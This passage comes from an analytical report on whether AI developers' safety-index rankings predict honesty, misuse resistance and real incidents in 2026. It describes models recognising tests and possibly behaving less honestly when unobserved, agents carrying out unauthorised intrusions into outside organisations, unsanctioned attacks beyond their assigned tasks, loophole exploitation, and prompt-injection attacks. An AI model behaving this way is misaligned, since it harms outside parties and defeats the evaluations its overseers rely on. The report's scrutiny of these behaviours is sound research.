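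Noise alone would pull rho towards zero, not far below it. It would also be strange for the most truthful developers to really become the least truthful within six months. The pattern of changes suggests a problem with the test. The four developers that scored 0.58 or more in winter 2025 all lost at least 0.12 points, while the other three moved by 0.03 or less. If one part of the truthfulness test had changed or stopped working, that could have lowered the scores of models that used to do well on that part. Until someone reruns the old models on the current version, the reversal is poor evidence about the developers.

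### False claims in the news

A model can repeat a false news story without lying. If it learned the story from its training data, it gives the same answer under pressure as it does to a neutral question, and MASK labels it honest. About an eighth of the private MASK examples ask a model to generate disinformation, but they measure whether it will write something that contradicts its neutral answer, not whether it can recognize a rumour.

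News organizations and their auditors test this more directly. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, presents chatbots with false claims and checks whether they repeat them. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union have had journalists assess assistants' answers to questions about the news. The safety index has no separate score for this, so it gives no news rankings to compare across its two sets of flagships.

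Rounds of such audits are harder to compare than rounds of MASK, because web search changes what the audits measure. Without search, an assistant depends on what its model learned in training, and it may decline to discuss last week's events. With search, it can find a correction, but it can also find the false story and repeat it with a link. Its result then depends partly on which sites the search engine returns, so a developer could rise or fall in an audit by changing its search supplier, even if it kept the same model. To learn whether the model had improved, an auditor would also need to test it with search switched off.

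### Do the leaders on misuse also lead on honesty?

Anthropic and OpenAI do well on tests of both lying and misuse. The table compares developers' ranks for lying on MASK with their ranks on four misuse tests from the same edition of the safety index. The only one not described earlier, Agent Red Teaming, measures how often attackers can make an AI agent break its rules, for instance by hiding instructions in what it reads.

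| Misuse test | Rho with MASK, winter 2025 | Rho with MASK, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| HELM Safety | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Agent Red Teaming | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Virology refusals | 0.85 | 0.48 |

All eight values are positive, so developers that resist misuse tend to lie less. But the two leaders account for much of this pattern. Without them, the summer 2026 values for the last three tests fall to between 0.12 and 0.30, while the value for AIR-Bench stays at 0.93. Z.ai rose to or near the top of both AIR-Bench and MASK in 2026, and frequent refusals would help a model on both.

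A buyer can't rely on misuse results to judge most developers' honesty. Alibaba Cloud ranked first on HELM Safety in summer 2026, but its model lied on 38.5% of the MASK examples. xAI ranked second on virology refusals but sixth of eight on MASK.

The last question is whether developers keep their honesty rankings longer than their misuse rankings. The table compares the same two editions for all developers with both scores. Machiavelli, also from the Center for AI Safety's collection, measures deception by models playing text-based games.

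| Test | What it measures | Developers | Rho between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusals | Misuse | 7 | 0.91 |
| HELM Safety (as published) | Misuse | 5 | 0.82 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Misuse | 6 | 0.54 |
| AIR-Bench | Misuse | 7 | 0.51 |
| Calibration error | Honesty about confidence | 7 | 0.89 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 7 | 0.54 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in games | 7 | 0.07 |
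| TrustLLM truthfulness | Factual reliability | 7 | −0.73 |

Misuse ranks look somewhat steadier than honesty ranks, since none of the four misuse values is below 0.5. But the two lowest honesty values come from the weakest measures of honesty. TrustLLM's truthfulness scores have the problem described above. Machiavelli is set in games, and Ren and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure lying directly. The seven developers were also within about 8 points of one another on Machiavelli in summer 2026. Ranks on MASK, the most direct test of lying, are about as stable as those on AIR-Bench and Agent Red Teaming.

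The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages results from MASK, Machiavelli, the calibration test, virology refusals, Agent Red Teaming and a measure of harmful acts in text adventures. Lower scores are safer. Anthropic scored 38.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 34.8 with Claude Opus 4.7, and came first each time, even though OpenAI overtook it on lying. Rho between the two editions is 0.75 for the whole index, higher than for MASK alone. xAI was third of the seven on the index both times, although it fell from third to sixth on lying.

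## Developers that changed place, and the incidents of 2026

Readers cannot tell from a change in rank what happened inside a company. Meta overtook xAI in the Future of Life Institute's safety index between winter 2025 and summer 2026. Anthropic stayed first even though it had dropped its best-known safety promise. The table compares changes at the three companies with their ranks in the index.

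| Developer | Change at the company | When | Next evidence cutoff | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Published a safety framework | Between October 2024 and July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 5th, 4th |
| Meta | Began rebuilding its AI technology | About July 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 5th, 6th |
| Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause | 24 February 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 1st, 1st |
| Meta | Published a new framework and a safety report | April 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 6th, 4th |
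| xAI | Left the institute's questionnaire unanswered | April to June 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 4th, 7th |

### Meta

Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and in 2025 the company ranked last among the six that the transparency index has scored every year. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came from a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch on 8 April that the team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI technology from scratch, so the work would have started around July 2025.

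The rebuilding was about four months old when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the winter 2025 index, in which Meta slipped a place. Meta rose only after it began publishing more. On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a stricter framework with a new section on losing control of a model. Meta also promised reports giving its test results and its reasons for releasing each model. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta’s Biggest AI Bet Yet* still described the first report as "upcoming", and Meta dated it 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Higher-ranked developers have also been late. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers scrutinized Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5.

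Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes some unflattering results. Without safeguards, the model probably reached the framework's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta added refusals and monitoring before release. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta continued the new practice for at least one more release, publishing a similar report for the Muse Spark 1.1 update in July (Meta, 2026).

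Meta would have come fourth without any of this. Its winter 2025 score of 1.10 would have been enough, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all fell below 0.9. Meta's score is better evidence than its rank that the company changed, since it was the only one of the eight to gain points. But its grades rose in domains that depend heavily on documents and fell in Current Harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

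Muse Spark may be a real improvement on Meta's earlier models. In winter 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick lied on about half of the MASK examples, more than any other developer's model. Meta reports a MASK score of 89.1 for Muse Spark, which appears to mean it lied on about 11% of them. That would have put Meta second in summer 2026, just behind OpenAI. Meta's figures for other developers' models are within about 2 points of the institute's for the same or neighbouring models, so Meta does not seem to have run an easier test.

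Muse Spark may behave less honestly when it isn't being tested. Meta found signs that recognizing a test had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly ones with publicly available materials, and the main MASK examples are public. If the result holds up, Meta's earlier rank on honesty was almost useless for predicting where its next flagship would rank. A developer effect presumably depends on the people, data and training methods that a company keeps, and Meta replaced much of what had produced Llama 4.

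Muse Spark did not improve Meta's position on every test. In Meta's own comparison with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, attempts to get help with cyber misuse succeeded least often with Muse Spark (9.0%, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the others), but prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo test succeeded most often against it (11.7%, compared with 3.0% or less).

### xAI

xAI published a safety framework between SaferAI's reviews of October 2024 and July 2025, and over roughly the same period it rose from fifth to fourth in the safety index.

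xAI's framework did not keep the company at its earlier rank. By 2026 xAI had updated the framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some of its thresholds and threat descriptions useful. But they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI had not defined who had authority to act when a model crossed one.

The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It is hard to tell when this changed, or whether it did. On 20 April 2026 the institute sent out a questionnaire with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and xAI failed to answer for the first time. The reviewers therefore lacked some of the most direct evidence on a point where they marked xAI down. xAI may have cut its safety work or just stopped describing it. Either would lower its grade, but only a cut would be likely to make its next model less safe.

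xAI's most serious publicized harm also contributed little to its fall. Reviewers criticized the company over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images on a large scale, including images of minors, but this counts under Current Harms, where xAI already had an F in winter 2025 and had little room to fall. Judging by the letter grades, about three quarters of the points it lost were in governance and information sharing.

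xAI's test results are mixed. Its score for refusing rule-breaking requests on AIR-Bench nearly doubled between the same two editions. But iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, which launched several months after the index, Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes in 50.9% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. A buyer who took xAI's lower rank as a warning would have correctly expected the loophole problem but not the improvement in refusals.

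### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its promises to delay depend on the competition:

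| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can show that they contain the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

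"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The table does not cover the case of a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although a pledge to pause would probably require the most sacrifice and matter the most there.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also says in its announcement that its tests often cannot show whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

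The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival advanced without equivalent ones. They also note that Anthropic has kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on overall risk. They prefer a weaker but honest promise to one the company would not keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their pledges without adopting the new reporting.

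Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical. He thinks the company has basically given up hard limits on releasing models and will now rely on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable, though he credits it with admitting this openly. The competitor conditions seem to have lasted, since version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective 8 July, still has an appendix for them.

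Little of this affected Anthropic's position in the index. It stayed first, and its score moved from 2.67 to 2.66.

### A retreat by the whole group

If every company's score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and doesn't show the decline. Unequal declines can also leave the ranking unchanged. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.36 points in winter 2025, so by summer 2026 its score could have fallen by almost 0.36 points more than OpenAI's and it would still have ranked first.

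The leading developers weakened their safety commitments together. The reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backtracked. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause, which Google DeepMind's chief executive had also supported. But none offered to stop first, and each made a pause conditional on rivals stopping too.

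The leaders' retreat from pledges to pause also had little effect on their scores, since such a pledge is only part of what reviewers consider under Safety Frameworks. If that domain's four indicators had equal weight, dropping a full letter grade on one of them would lower a company's overall score by 0.04 points, and a more detailed framework document could easily offset that.

Conditional promises also make companies' safety levels depend on each other. If several developers each promise only to match the others, one company's weaker safeguards can lower what the rest are committed to. The safety ranking could then stay the same while all of them became less careful. To detect this, a reader would have to compare each company's policy with its earlier versions.

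### Intrusions that came to light after June

After the 3 June evidence cutoff for the summer 2026 index, unauthorized intrusions by models from its top four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) became known.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. One of the models was Claude Opus 4.7, which had put Anthropic first on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, part of the evidence for the same edition. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

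These incidents are a better test of the ranking than earlier ones because nobody had disclosed them when the reviewers graded the companies. The index now has an indicator for safety incidents, so past harm lowers a company's grade, which automatically creates some agreement between past harm and rank.

If exactly four of the nine companies had an intrusion, and rank made no difference, the chance that they would be the top four is 1 in 126. That makes luck a poor explanation, but the companies do not divide as cleanly as this calculation assumes, because the reviewers had already recorded an incident at Alibaba Cloud, in sixth place, in which an agent acted without permission.

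### Agents tested by the AI Security Institute

Incidents happen under different conditions at each company, but a tester can give several models the same task. In one study, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had equal opportunities and were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. It could be more likely than that if many of the 17 actions came from the same few runs.

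The other study compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported that Astra, without being asked, completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's usual filters for cyber misuse.

OpenAI's rate was therefore more than four times as high with its next model. Someone who chose OpenAI because Sol took so few unsanctioned actions in the other study would have had little reason to expect this. But the rates depend on both a model's readiness to attack and its ability to finish. If both models started an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol finished about 21% of its attacks and Astra about 97%, their success rates would be 6.3% and 29.2%. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would show whether Astra was more inclined to attack or only better at finishing attacks.

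### Did the ranking miss what mattered?

These events may mean that the index rewards things that do not prevent intrusions. Anthropic leads the index with a detailed framework and good disclosure, yet its models broke into outside organizations, and its Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's study. Consistent with this reading, the index's own reviewers thought companies paid too little attention to risks from models in internal use. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers advised the company to assess such risks first. But most companies shared this weakness, so it could not have changed their order much.

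The other reading is that leading companies have more incidents to report because they run more capable agents, test them more and disclose more. Consider two invented firms:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Intrusions per 100,000 runs | 1 | 4 |
| Actual intrusions | 10 | 4 |
| Share noticed and disclosed | 80% | 25% |
| Disclosed intrusions | 8 | 1 |

Firm B's agents are four times as likely to break in on any given run, but Firm A discloses eight times as many intrusions.

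There is good evidence that the leaders differ from lower-ranked developers in capability and disclosure. The institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. A weaker agent could not break into many systems. DeepSeek, near the bottom of the index, did not have a top-ten model when the institute chose which companies to assess. The top three companies also have the best grades for information sharing, so an intrusion at DeepSeek or Mistral would probably be less likely to become public.

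But this cannot excuse everything. Meta reported that Muse Spark was clearly behind Claude Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks, so unless a later model was responsible, a company could end up on the list without having the model best at cyberattacks. The Hugging Face case also suggests that someone else may notice a leading company's incident before the company does. Unequal disclosure cannot explain the AI Security Institute's results, because the institute observed the agents itself.

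Those results still don't show that a lower-ranked developer would do better, since neither comparison gives a rate for a company outside the top two. Gray Swan's tracker covers more developers, although it measures loophole exploitation, not intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and models from Z.ai were among the worst. The exception was Google, which ranked third in the index but whose Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok on the tracker.

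A developer's rank seems to be some indication of how its agents behave under equal conditions, at least for the top two, but disclosed intrusions are a poor way to check this. The disclosures would be much more useful if companies also published how many agent runs they had monitored and how they searched for intrusions. Outsiders could then compare rates and see whether a company that reported no intrusions had looked for any.
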